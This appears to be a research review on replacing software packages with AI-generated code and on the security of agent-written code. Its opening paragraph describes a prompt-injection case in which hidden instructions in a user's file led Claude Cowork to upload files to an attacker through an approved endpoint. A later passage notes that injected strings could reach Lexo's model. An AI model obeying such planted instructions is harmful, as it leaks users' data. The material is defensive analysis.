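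A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that needs access to Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The network rule allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

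Anthropic attributes these failures to a proxy it had built itself and says the established isolation software held up. This is some evidence for using maintained software, at least for the sandbox. A team that relies on confinement to make generated utilities safe would take an unnecessary risk by having an agent generate the sandbox too.

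## Does a generated replacement behave like the package it replaces?

A sandbox limits the damage a program can do, but it doesn't make the program correct. When a team replaces a package with generated code, which is called *regeneration*, the new code has to do the old package's job, even in cases the team has never considered. Three research groups have tested regeneration, but their success rates aren't directly comparable because one wanted only the behaviour a single project used, another general-purpose Python modules, and the third small functions free of hidden malware.

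### Replacing only what a project uses

Singla and Davis (2026) studied *use-case-oriented regeneration*, in which an agent rewrites only the part of a package that one project uses. They had already done something similar for their own software, which needed to convert mathematical formulas from MathML, a web format, to Microsoft Office's format. Using an existing converter would have raised licensing questions, required more vetting and added Java to their servers. Claude instead wrote a 1,400-line converter in an hour, plus 1,500 lines of tests. The converter worked on their examples on the first try.

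Suppose a project *R* uses a package *P*. The project can observe the package's behaviour only through its own calls, inputs, settings and tests. Write π(*P*) for that observable part. A full replacement would have to match *P* on every possible input, but a local replacement *L* only has to satisfy

π(*L*) ≡ π(*P*)

where ≡ means that the two behave the same. For example, a project that only asks which of two version numbers is newer doesn't need the package's code for handling ranges of versions.

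The experiment used nine JavaScript packages and 20 projects for each, for a total of 180 package-project pairs. Every project had to build cleanly and pass its other checks, such as tests, before the agent started. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus, found each use of the package, wrote local code to replace it, changed the calls to use that code, and deleted the package from the project's list of dependencies. It could rerun the checks and revise its work when something failed.

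| Package | Job | Checks that failed afterwards | Projects with no failures | Average exports, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoid | Random identifiers | 0 of 2,118 | 20 of 20 | 5 → 1.4 |
| change-case | Capitalisation styles | 37 of 20,917 | 19 of 20 | 14 → 0.4 |
| chalk | Coloured terminal text | 1 of 4,716 | 19 of 20 | 64 → 5.0 |
| express | Web server framework | 6 of 1,170 | 18 of 20 | 11 → 3.2 |
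| semver | Version numbers | 2 of 5,111 | 18 of 20 | 45 → 9.8 |
| postcss | Style sheets | 3 of 2,292 | 18 of 20 | 25 → 1.0 |
| lodash | General utilities | 104 of 12,804 | 16 of 20 | 306 → 19.4 |
| axios | Web requests | 4 of 7,513 | 18 of 20 | 33 → 6.4 |
| zod | Data validation | 0 of 7,993 | 20 of 20 | 236 → 4.1 |
| All nine | | 157 of 64,634 | 166 of 180 | 82.1 → 5.6 |

With the replacements, 99.8% of the checks still passed, but 14 of the 180 projects (8%) had at least one failure. The 8% figure is more useful to a team, because a single failed check can mean a broken feature, and the 99.8% includes checks that never use the package. Both figures miss any behaviour that a project relies on in production but doesn't test.

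A package's *exports* are the functions and other names it makes available to programs. The generated replacements had 93% fewer exports overall than the nine original packages. Lodash and zod heavily influence this figure because they had almost three-quarters of the original exports. When all nine packages are weighted equally, the reduction is 87%. Fewer exports usually mean less to review, though one export may contain ten lines of code or thousands.

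The experiment comes from Singla's (2026) thesis, *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems*. Singla counts only a package's uses in the project's own code, so a removed package may still be installed as a dependency of another package.

### The 14 failures

Some replacements missed special rules. A *prerelease* is a trial version such as 1.3.0-beta.1. By default, semver rejects that version for the range ^1.2.0, even though it falls between 1.2.0 and 2.0.0, because people who ask for a stable release rarely want a trial one. An agent that sees only ordinary version numbers in a project's calls may not know to include this rule.

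Lodash's deep cloning, which copies an object and everything nested inside it, was another difficulty. A common shortcut is to convert the object to text and back, but this turns dates into strings and fails if an object contains itself. Agents also had trouble with lodash's chained calls, where each function passes its result to the next.

Other failures involved type identity. JavaScript's instanceof operator tests whether an object belongs to a particular class. An object from a generated version-number class can have the same fields and functions as a semver object and still fail this test, because it belongs to a different class. Singla and Davis name both semver and zod as examples of this problem, although their results show no failed checks for zod.

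The remaining failures came from close ties to a framework. Express recognises an error handler by its four parameters, so a replacement has to count parameters too. Similarly, some testing tools intercept Axios requests before they reach the network, so a replacement can send requests correctly and still break tests that rely on them.

In each case the agent handled the common path but missed a less common one that the project happened to test. A project with weaker tests could have the same mistakes and still pass all its tests. Singla and Davis therefore recommend regeneration, with human review, for small, stable and well-tested uses, and consider it riskier for security-sensitive code. They also want teams to record where each replacement came from, so they can check whether later fixes to the package apply to it.

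### Python modules checked against the originals

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes zerodep, a collection of 44 single-file Python modules that were written with the help of language models and use no third-party packages. For the 39 modules that replace an existing library, the tests give both versions the same input and compare the results.

All 44 modules pass their tests. This is good evidence that the standard library is enough for many utilities, but it doesn't measure how often a model gets one right unaided, because the developers kept revising the modules. The 14 simplest typically took one to three rounds and about ten minutes each. The 13 largest took at least five rounds and more than an hour, and a person always had to help design them. Some modules deliberately leave out features of the packages they replace.

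Nineteen modules were more than twice as fast as the originals, 11 were within a factor of two, and six ran at less than half the speed. For the other eight, relative speed depended on the task.

| Module | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|
| JSON files with comments | 75–115 times faster |
| HTTP client | 18–32 times faster |
| YAML configuration files | 6–7 times faster |
| PNG images | 7–45 times slower |
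| Protocol Buffers, a compact data format | 6–72 times slower |
| AES encryption in pure Python | 300–17,000 times slower |

The fast modules left out plugin systems and other general-purpose layers. The slow ones replaced libraries whose busiest parts run as compiled code, which handles individual bytes far faster than Python does. The AES module runs 1.5 to 8 times faster than the package it replaces when it is set to pass its work to OpenSSL, an established cryptographic library on the user's computer. A project that uses this option still depends on a maintained cryptographic library, although that library doesn't come from PyPI.

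Replacing all 39 libraries removes 88 distinct packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts. Ding and Stevens call these packages transitive dependencies, but their count covers everything the installer fetched, including the libraries themselves. A project that uses three of the modules gets only a small part of the benefit. None of the 88 packages had a known vulnerability in the versions tested, so the benefit comes from trusting fewer people.

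Ding and Stevens also count zero outside maintainers for zerodep, which is correct only if zerodep's own developers are excluded. Users copy modules into their projects with one command and fetch newer versions with another, so they are trusting the people who run zerodep. A malicious update could reach these users much as it would through PyPI. A team whose own agent writes the module avoids that risk but has to do its own checking.

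### Agreeing on the behaviour first

A stricter test ran the generated modules against human-written test suites that the models had not seen. The YAML module passed all 67 tests, and a module that loads settings from a file passed 53 of 56. A Markdown converter passed 80 of 110. A module for retrying failed operations passed only 7 of 36, and one for locking files passed none of 13. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests used names that the generated code didn't provide.

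Ding and Stevens attribute most of this to incomplete specifications, which left out function and parameter names. A developer who wants a drop-in replacement would still have to rename them, but at least a missing name causes an obvious error. Differences like those in the Markdown converter are more worrying, because a program may keep running with slightly different output.

The developers addressed this by writing a *contract* for each module before generating the code. It lists the functions, their required behaviour, the errors they should raise and any features to leave out. One model session writes the code, and a separate session writes tests from the contract without seeing that code, so the tests are less likely to repeat any misreading of the contract.

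They then introduced *contract-linked review*, in which a reviewer could report a breach of a particular clause in a fixed contract or a problem with code quality, but couldn't propose new behaviour. Earlier, model reviewers without a fixed contract had suggested 19 to 34 changes per module, including changes to its intended behaviour. Applying those changes lowered compatibility with outside tests by 5.5 percentage points. With contract-linked review, the number of findings fell to four or five per module, and compatibility stopped falling.

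Security therefore depends heavily on the contract. If the contract for an archive extractor doesn't require it to reject paths outside the destination folder, a reviewer may consider the missing check out of scope. Reviewers could refer gaps in the contract to the developer, but in the reported trials they never did.

### Rebuilding a package from examples

Some packages work properly and also do something malicious. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues) says that event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, had about two million downloads a week in 2018. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* says that an attacker took over as maintainer and added a dependency called flatmap-stream. Flatmap-stream contained encrypted code, hidden in a file that looked like test data.

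The decryption key was the description of the application using the package, so the encrypted code could be decrypted only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. There it changed the release build so that the finished app would steal private keys from customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. In every other project the package worked normally. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event stream* reports that nobody noticed the code for two and a half months.

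Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Lexo*, present a system that rebuilds such packages without having to recognise the malware. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the source code of each function and writes inputs to exercise it, with up to three rounds to reach more of the code.
2. Lexo runs the original function on those inputs in an isolated environment and records each result.
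3. A separate model session receives the inputs and results, but not the source code. It describes a suitable algorithm in words and then writes a new function.
4. Lexo checks that the new function gives the recorded result for every input, then runs the original developers' tests if there are any.

The recorded examples filter out malicious behavior that doesn't change a function's output. Suppose a function adds spaces to the left of a string, so that "7" with a width of 3 becomes "  7". A malicious version might also read a password file and send it to an attacker, but the recorded example would be the same. Because the example contains no trace of the password file, nothing prompts the second session to write code that reads one.

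For flatmap-stream, Lexo recorded 13 examples that reached 74% of the code and didn't trigger the theft. The new version matched all 13 and passed event-stream's five tests. This took about ten minutes and cost $0.10. Lexo also removed the malicious behaviour from the other attacks that Lamprou and colleagues tried, some real and some made for the experiment. When they gave GPT-5 mini the source code and asked it to remove anything malicious, it missed some of the attacks. It missed one in a string-padding package, which downloaded and ran code, because the download looked like an ordinary operation.

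In a test on 147 harmless packages, Lexo with GPT-5 mini rebuilt 86 correctly and rejected its versions of the other 61. Of those rejected versions, 43 didn't match the recorded examples, and 18 matched every example but failed the original developers' tests. Without those tests, Lexo would have accepted 104 packages, about one in six of them wrong. The results also depended heavily on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Lexo rebuilt only 59 correctly.

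Lexo handles only a narrow range of packages. It works best on functions of up to about 150 lines. It rejects any that use files, the network or the clock, so it can't replace an HTTP client or an archive extractor. A random-identifier function wouldn't work either, because it should give a different result each time and Lexo looks for an exact match.

The filter also lets through anything that affects the results. If a malicious function always returns an attacker's web address instead of the correct one, the examples will contain that address and the new function will return it too. Accidental flaws can also pass through.

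Lamprou and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. This assumption is significant because the first session reads code that an attacker may have written. Lexo strips comments from the inputs so they can't describe the malicious behaviour to the second session, but strings in the inputs and results still get through and could contain instructions.

### An identifier function that passes its tests

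The generated replacement for nanoid in Singla and Davis's experiment draws a random byte for each character. It keeps the last six bits, which give a number from 0 to 63, and uses that number to pick from a 64-character alphabet. Four of the byte's 256 possible values map to each character, so each has a probability of 4/256.

Suppose a team asks an agent to remove hyphens and underscores from its identifiers, leaving only the 62 letters and digits. If the agent shortens the alphabet and changes nothing else, the code still generates the numbers 62 and 63, which no longer match a character, and JavaScript inserts the word "undefined" in their place. A 21-character identifier has a 1 − (62/64)^21, or about 49%, chance of containing this error at least once, so even a simple test will soon fail.

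The agent might fix this by dividing the byte by 62 and using the remainder. This always gives a valid character, but eight of the 62 characters will appear more often than the others because a byte has 256 possible values, which don't divide evenly by 62.

| Method | Probability of each character | Passes a format test? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 characters, last six bits | 4/256 | Yes |
| 62 characters, last six bits | 4/256, but 8/256 for "undefined" | No, in about half of identifiers |
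| 62 characters, remainder | 5/256 for eight characters, 4/256 for 54 | Yes |
| 62 characters, last six bits, with a new draw after 62 or 63 | 1/62 | Yes |

A format test checks only an identifier's length and characters, so it accepts both the biased version and the correct one in the last row. In this example, the agent introduced the bias in response to a failed format test.

The harm is small for a 21-character identifier. The likeliest identifiers are about 56 times more probable than they should be, but the chance of guessing any particular one is still about 1 in 2^119. The harm is greater in practice for short codes. With six characters, an attacker who starts with codes made only of the favoured characters is about three times as likely to succeed with each guess.

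Counting how often each character appears would expose the problem. In a sample of 100,000 characters, each favoured character should appear about 1,953 times and each of the others about 1,563 times. According to Evil Martians' *Nano ID*, the package's developers test its output for uniformity. However, the agents in the experiment worked with the tests of the projects that used the package, not the package's own tests.

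A version based on Math.random() could pass even a test for uniformity, producing every character equally often, and still be predictable. That would make it much more dangerous than the biased version. Someone would have to read the code to see where the random numbers came from.

### A web framework with 2,000 tests

The same problem has occurred on a much larger scale. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner used Claude in February 2026 to build vinext, a re-creation of the popular web framework Next.js for Cloudflare. Vinext cost about $1,100 in model use and covered 94% of the original's interface. It had more than 1,700 automated tests and 380 browser tests, including some from Next.js. Faulkner warned users that it was experimental.

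Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, soon reported 24 problems they had confirmed by hand. In one of the worst, visitors could receive each other's login sessions if their requests arrived at the same time. The tests had not covered this case because they sent only one request at a time.

Next.js doesn't put a response in its shared cache if the request contains login details. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, this rule was in neither the documentation nor the tests, and vinext lacked it, so vinext could send one user's private data to everyone who requested the same address.

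Pedhapati and Jaiswal's company sells AI security testing, so it benefits from publicity about flaws like these. Vercel, which makes Next.js, also has a commercial interest. Its chief executive, posting as @rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. But the examples are specific, and Cloudflare fixed the problems.

The rewrite added flaws of its own, but it also avoided some of the original's. In May 2026, React's developers and Vercel disclosed a group of flaws affecting React and Next.js. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the latest vinext release had none of them, partly because it lacked some of the affected features. Its users still needed an up-to-date version of React, which vinext relies on. Most people would regenerate utilities far smaller than a framework, but a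 small utility can just as easily leave out an unwritten rule.

### What a comparison with the original can show

Singla and Davis suggest *differential testing*, which runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares the results. The zerodep developers tested their modules this way. Differential testing can find mistakes that a project's own tests miss if someone chooses inputs that expose them.

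*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applied the method to AI-written bug fixes with PatchDiff, a new tool that compares an AI's fix with the developers' own. PatchDiff concentrates on the code that the fix changed. This focus seems to matter, since errors kept Pynguin, a general test generator, from producing a test file for all but 3 of 133 fixes.

A replacement can behave differently from the original package without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that two versions may give different but equally acceptable results, or may differ on inputs that the requirements don't mention. Someone then has to decide whether the difference matters. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the replacement is correct either, because tests of this kind can show that a fix is wrong but not that it is right, as *Decided or Open?*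 (2026) notes.

If the original package has a security flaw, a replacement that matches it perfectly has the flaw too. Comparing the two also requires someone to install and run the original, which may be the package the team no longer trusts, so they should do this in a sandbox with no secrets.

### Copying or trimming the package

A team can avoid unwanted updates without generating a replacement by *vendoring* the package, which means copying its source code into the project. The copy behaves exactly like the version it came from, and a later malicious release can't change it unless someone copies that release too. Google keeps its third-party code this way. But vendoring preserves any flaws or malicious code in the copied version, and the team may have to copy the package's own dependencies as well.

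Another option is to keep the package but ship less code by removing the parts the project doesn't use. *Tree shaking* leaves out code that the project's build tools classify as unreachable. *Debloating* is the broader term for removing unneeded code, sometimes based on which parts run.

| Method | Code in the finished program | Malicious code already in the package | A later malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
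| Vendoring | An exact copy | Stays | Stays out unless someone copies it |
| Trimming | Part of the original | Stays if the tool considers it necessary | Can arrive with an update |
| Regeneration | New code | Usually goes, unless the agent copies it | Stays out |

Tree shaking does little against attacks during installation, because it happens after the installer has fetched the package and run any permitted scripts. A debloating tool that keeps only the code that runs during testing may remove the check that rejects dangerous archives if no test includes one.

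Some dependencies don't need replacing. Ding and Stevens cite a 2021 study that found 75% of dependencies in Maven, a package system for Java, were bloated. A team should therefore look for packages it can delete before asking an agent to rewrite any.

For a small package that the team has read and found clean, vendoring is usually safer than regeneration, because it stops automatic updates without introducing new mistakes. The team should record the package's name and version so it can still match the copy to security advisories. Regeneration makes more sense when a project needs a small part of a package that is too large or tangled to copy, as when Karpathy had Claude extract 150 lines' worth of functionality from torchao.

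## Is generated code more vulnerable than maintained code?

No published experiment appears to compare the vulnerabilities in ordinary utilities written by agents with those in maintained packages that do the same jobs. Researchers have instead measured how often agents write code that works but can be exploited. The rates are high, but most of these tests don't include a maintained package for comparison, and the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

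The comparison is between new code and code whose maintainers have already fixed some of its flaws. Packages can contain AI-written code too, so the difference isn't really whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

### Rebuilding code that once had a flaw

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. Of these, 115 came from public CVE records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java applications. For each flaw, the researchers removed the code around it and asked an agent to write it again at three scales: only the functions that had contained the flaw, whole files, and either a whole small project or a section of a bigger one, usually limited to 8,000 lines. This gave 450 tasks in seven languages.

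The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Experts checked that no clause gave away the fix or required the original mistake. The agents could build and run their code, but they had no internet access and never saw the tests that would grade it. One set of tests checked that the program worked, and another attacked it while it was running, for example by giving it a file path that led outside the permitted folder. As a control, Wu and colleagues pasted the fix into the flawed code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed the attack tests.

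Six agents tried every task once. Their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent on security, which ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and withstood the attacks in 113 tasks, or 25.1%. The other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7% of tasks. In another 297 tasks, Fable 5's code worked but was vulnerable, so someone who accepted its code whenever it worked would have accepted vulnerable code about seven times in ten.

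Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used Qwen3.8-Max to draft the tests and instructions. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the combined measure, so there is no obvious sign that this helped it. Fable 5 would probably have scored slightly higher if Anthropic's safety filter had not blocked some of its attempts.

The table shows averages for the six agents, calculated from Wu and colleagues' results.

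| Task | Median amount of code removed | Code worked | Code worked and withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 94 lines | 93% | 22% |
| Files | 480 lines | 88% | 19% |
| Project, or a section of it | 2,480 lines | 80% | 23% |

The models produced less working code on larger tasks, but about as much secure code. Wu and colleagues' figures show that security declined from the smallest tasks to the largest for three of the six models, although they write that it held steady or improved for all six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined the most, from 22.7% to 16.0%, mainly because much of its code for large tasks didn't work. GPT-5.6-Sol improved the most, from 20.0% to 30.7%. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the old design, whereas an agent building a whole module can choose a safer one.

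Two features of the design limit how much this result weakens the case for generating only small utilities. Each small task covers the exact place where someone once made a mistake, so it isn't a typical small function. The attacks also test for the same known flaw at every size, so an agent that writes 2,480 lines isn't penalized for a new vulnerability elsewhere in them.

### Defences that nobody asked for

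The agents avoided some kinds of flaw much more often than others. These figures combine all six agents and all three task sizes.

| Type of flaw | Original flaws | Code worked | Code worked and withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of stored data | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection, where a program runs a user's input as a command or query | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
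| Unsafe deserialization, where incoming data can create harmful objects | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Missing input checks and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery, where an attacker chooses what a server fetches | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues think agents include a defence when it is part of writing the code well, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading its first item. Agents usually leave out defences that depend on a rule about how people will use the program.

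One task came from syft, a tool that lists a program's components. The agents had to restore a group of settings that included a password, and all six wrote code that printed the password in syft's reports. Other settings appeared there, and the agents followed the same convention. Fable 5 checked that the group appeared in the report and described this as the intended result. The instructions said that the group should appear there, so a developer who had read nothing else might have made the same mistake. A general-purpose package for loading settings wouldn't necessarily prevent it either, because different programs have different settings to keep secret.

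Path traversal, a flaw that affects carelessly written archive extractors, is more relevant to small utilities. It accounts for 18 of the 150 original flaws, more than any other weakness. The agents wrote working code that avoided it in 23.1% of attempts. LSCBench has no category for predictable random numbers or faulty encryption, so it offers little evidence about generated functions that create identifiers or about cryptographic libraries.

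Generated code can also be insecure because it misuses a package. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write a feature that imported settings from an archive of YAML files. It wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a problem with corrupt archives, but none of them tried a malicious file. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, yet all four attacks succeeded. The code read the files with SnakeYAML, an established library, in its default mode, which lets a file create almost any object it names. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode.

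Security experts also read 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model. They found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. This copying complicates Huntley's argument that a model can safely write a common function because its training data included so many examples, since some of those examples may predate the fix.

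Agents can write more secure code than the main results suggest. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the combined score rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents they retested, although the agents still failed most tasks.

### Why 25% is not an error rate

LSCBench contains only tasks where a real project had already shipped a flaw. Suppose that maintainers and agents each write the same 1,000 functions, and each group gets 100 of them wrong. On a benchmark built from the 100 functions that the maintainers got wrong, the maintainers' original code necessarily scores 0%. The agents are equally careful, but their score depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the maintainers'. They will get about ten of these functions wrong and score about 90% if the mistakes are unrelated, or score 0% if they are exactly the same.

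LSCBench's low scores could mean that agents tend to go wrong where people did, or that they go wrong very often everywhere, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. It also favours difficult cases, because Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by fix size and project size, then chose the hardest in each language while keeping a range of weaknesses. A team therefore can't use the 25.1% figure to estimate what share of its generated utilities will be secure, or to conclude that agents write worse first drafts than maintainers.

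Older studies of first-draft code disagree with each other. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) summarises three studies of early AI assistants. One found that developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, another found no significant difference on low-level C tasks, and the third found that models and people performed about equally well. Current agents differ too much from those assistants for these studies to settle the question now.

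A team choosing between a package and generated code needs to compare the generated code with the package's fixed version, because that is what it would install. LSCBench clearly favours the package. In 66% of tasks, Fable 5's rewrite worked but brought back a flaw that the package had fixed. However, the fixed versions were guaranteed a perfect score, because Wu and colleagues included a project only if its fixed version passed every attack test. The benchmark also tests only for flaws that someone has already found and repaired, and the current release may contain others that a rewrite would happen to avoid.

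### Old flaws in rewritten libraries

The closest evidence on that comparison comes from SafeLibs, a project that uses agents to rewrite established C libraries in Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, a common source of serious vulnerabilities in C. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) report in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that SafeLibs has rewritten 24 libraries, including libpng, which reads PNG images, and libgcrypt, which provides encryption. Each rewrite is meant to be a direct replacement for the original.

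The rewritten libraries are more memory-safe, but C libraries also have flaws that Rust can't prevent, such as a missing rule about which inputs to accept. SafeLibs told its agents about each library's past vulnerabilities of this kind and instructed the agents not to repeat them. Bajaj and colleagues then gave an agent details of these old flaws and had it search each rewritten library for them once. It found an average of several per library that the rewrite had reintroduced.

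This test is more realistic than LSCBench in one way, because the agents rewrote whole libraries with a list of past mistakes to consult. The result suggests that such a list isn't enough to keep agents from repeating those mistakes. A maintainer's fix may be a single line whose purpose is clear only to someone who knows the attack, and an agent can read a description of the attack and still write code that allows it. Bajaj and colleagues point out that earlier rewrites by human developers also brought back bugs that the original projects had fixed.

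The report on SafeLibs is only a few paragraphs long and omits counts for individual libraries, the severity of the flaws, and how the researchers confirmed them. The last omission matters because the same researchers found that many of their agents' reports on other software were false alarms. They also run SafeLibs, although this finding is unfavorable to the project. Because the search concentrated on old flaws, it can't show how many new ones the agents introduced or whether the libraries became safer overall.

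Replacing most small utilities with generated code would be a worse trade than having an agent rewrite a C library in Rust. The Rust rewrite adds memory safety, but JavaScript and Python already prevent most memory errors. A team that replaces a JavaScript package with generated JavaScript runs the same risk of bringing back old flaws without that gain. Packages that contain compiled C code are an exception.

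### Flaws that spread through a project

Generated code can also pick up flaws from the project around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of the existing code.

In the more realistic of their two experiments, the researchers chose 20 known memory flaws in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each flaw, they removed the code where it had been and prepared two copies of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere was secure and one in which it was insecure. They confirmed that these edits hadn't changed whether the original attack worked. Five agents then tried each version five times.

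In one task, from the smart card toolset OpenSC, the agent had to write code that added an identifier to the end of a file's path. Another source file in the project did something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that the path had room for the identifier if that source file did, but otherwise left the check out, and the original attack then worked.

Across the experiment, the five agents more often wrote code that built successfully and withstood the attack when the nearby code was secure, with an average gap of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 91% of attempts with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code nearby. The 20 flaws, like those in LSCBench, came from places where people had made mistakes, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday work. But the agents did the same tasks in both versions, so the selection of tasks can't explain the gap.

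Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a short instruction.

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't copy bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking an agent to be consistent with the rest of the project, a common and sensible request, made every agent here more likely to repeat existing flaws. Warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In the other experiment, the warning also made agents less likely to copy good examples, so it seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general.

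That second experiment used 96 tasks in which agents built small web applications. Up to five finished applications, none needed for the task, sat in neighbouring folders. The effects were smaller. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Neighbours with flaws that couldn't apply to the new application made little consistent difference. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than just becoming careless when they see bad code.

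When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

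When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence by itself, but here it is consistent with the experiment's results.

An agent may copy security flaws from the code around it. For example, it might include a path check when it writes an archive extractor for one project, but omit the check in another because an old upload feature in the next folder lacks one. A package doesn't have this weakness, because its maintainers write it without seeing the projects that import it. The risk of copied flaws is another reason to avoid duplicated code. Teams should also name the functions they want an agent to call, and not just ask it to match the existing style.

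### Do newer models write safer code?

Newer models do write safer code, but not on every weakness. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive releases from each. Every model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 small tasks, producing 380,800 programs in total. Each task asked for a single function without mentioning security, and the researchers tested whether the answer worked and whether it withstood an attack. They called the share of answers that worked but did not withstand the attack the *functionality-security gap*.

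For OpenAI's main models, the gap between working answers and secure working answers fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's gap barely changed and was 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its working answers rose from 69% to 94% and its secure working answers rose by about as much. In all seven families, the newest main model wrote secure working code more often than the first, but none closed the gap.

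These figures depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers worked but were vulnerable 13% of the time when Santos de Moura and colleagues asked it for short, separate functions. The rate was 64% in LSCBench, which ran the model as an agent inside real projects and deliberately chose hard cases. Many small utilities are more like the short functions, but those tasks came from an existing benchmark, CWEval, and also target known weaknesses, so 13% isn't a normal error rate either.

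Some new models brought back flaws that older ones had avoided. GPT-4o's working answers never read past the end of stored data, but those from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any new model. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also tended to turn a plain text search into a pattern search, which an attacker can overload with a carefully chosen pattern. The benchmark has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so these results suggest where to look but aren't reliable rates. The tasks are also older than most of the models and may have appeared in their training data, which could exaggerate the overall improvement.

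The study left out Anthropic's Claude models because earlier research had already covered them on the same benchmark. That research found that their gap had narrowed but not closed.

The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, a company that sells software security tools, is more pessimistic. It gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first edition. Models complete 80 coding tasks in four programming languages, all designed around four types of weakness, without any advice about security. Veracode then checks the results with its own code scanner, which doesn't run the code and so can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. The headline results count only valid syntax and security, so they don't show whether the code did what it was supposed to do.

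The overall average of 56% depends on the mix of tasks, because pass rates varied widely between types of task. Models passed 87% of the tasks on choosing cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Veracode also reports averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. These are all below 56%, so Veracode must have calculated them for a different group of models.

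Each company's models may be improving even though the average across a changing list of models is flat. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared successive models within each family and ran the code, so their study is better evidence about progress. Almost every model in both tests handled log injection badly. The best score in Veracode's tests isn't rising steadily, since GPT-5.5 led in 2026 with 68% and GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% on the same 80 tasks in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025). Veracode has an interest in the conclusion that AI-written code needs more checking, and its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends the company's own products for repairing flaws and blocking dangerous packages.

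The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. Sun and colleagues tested them only on the C and C++ tasks, and both wrote much less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Later models may do better, but a team can't assume that an upgrade will help with the weakness it cares about.

### Safe defaults in maintained libraries

Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the same mistake could be common in one language and rare in another, often because of the libraries available. One task involved signed tokens, which a program can use to confirm that someone has logged in. Python's library requires the programmer to name the signing methods to accept before it will read a token, and only 4% of the working Python answers were insecure. The Go answers usually checked the signature but accepted too many signing methods, and 73% were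 insecure.

There was a similar difference in code for reading YAML files. In Python, where the task's starting code imported an unsafe way of reading them, 80% of working answers were insecure. None were insecure in JavaScript, where the library was safe by default.

Archive extraction is a partial exception, because models did better when they had to write the code themselves. In C and C++, they copied an example from the task that had no path check, and in Python they called a built-in function without turning on its filter. In Go, they had neither an example nor a built-in function to rely on, and most of the answers included a path check.

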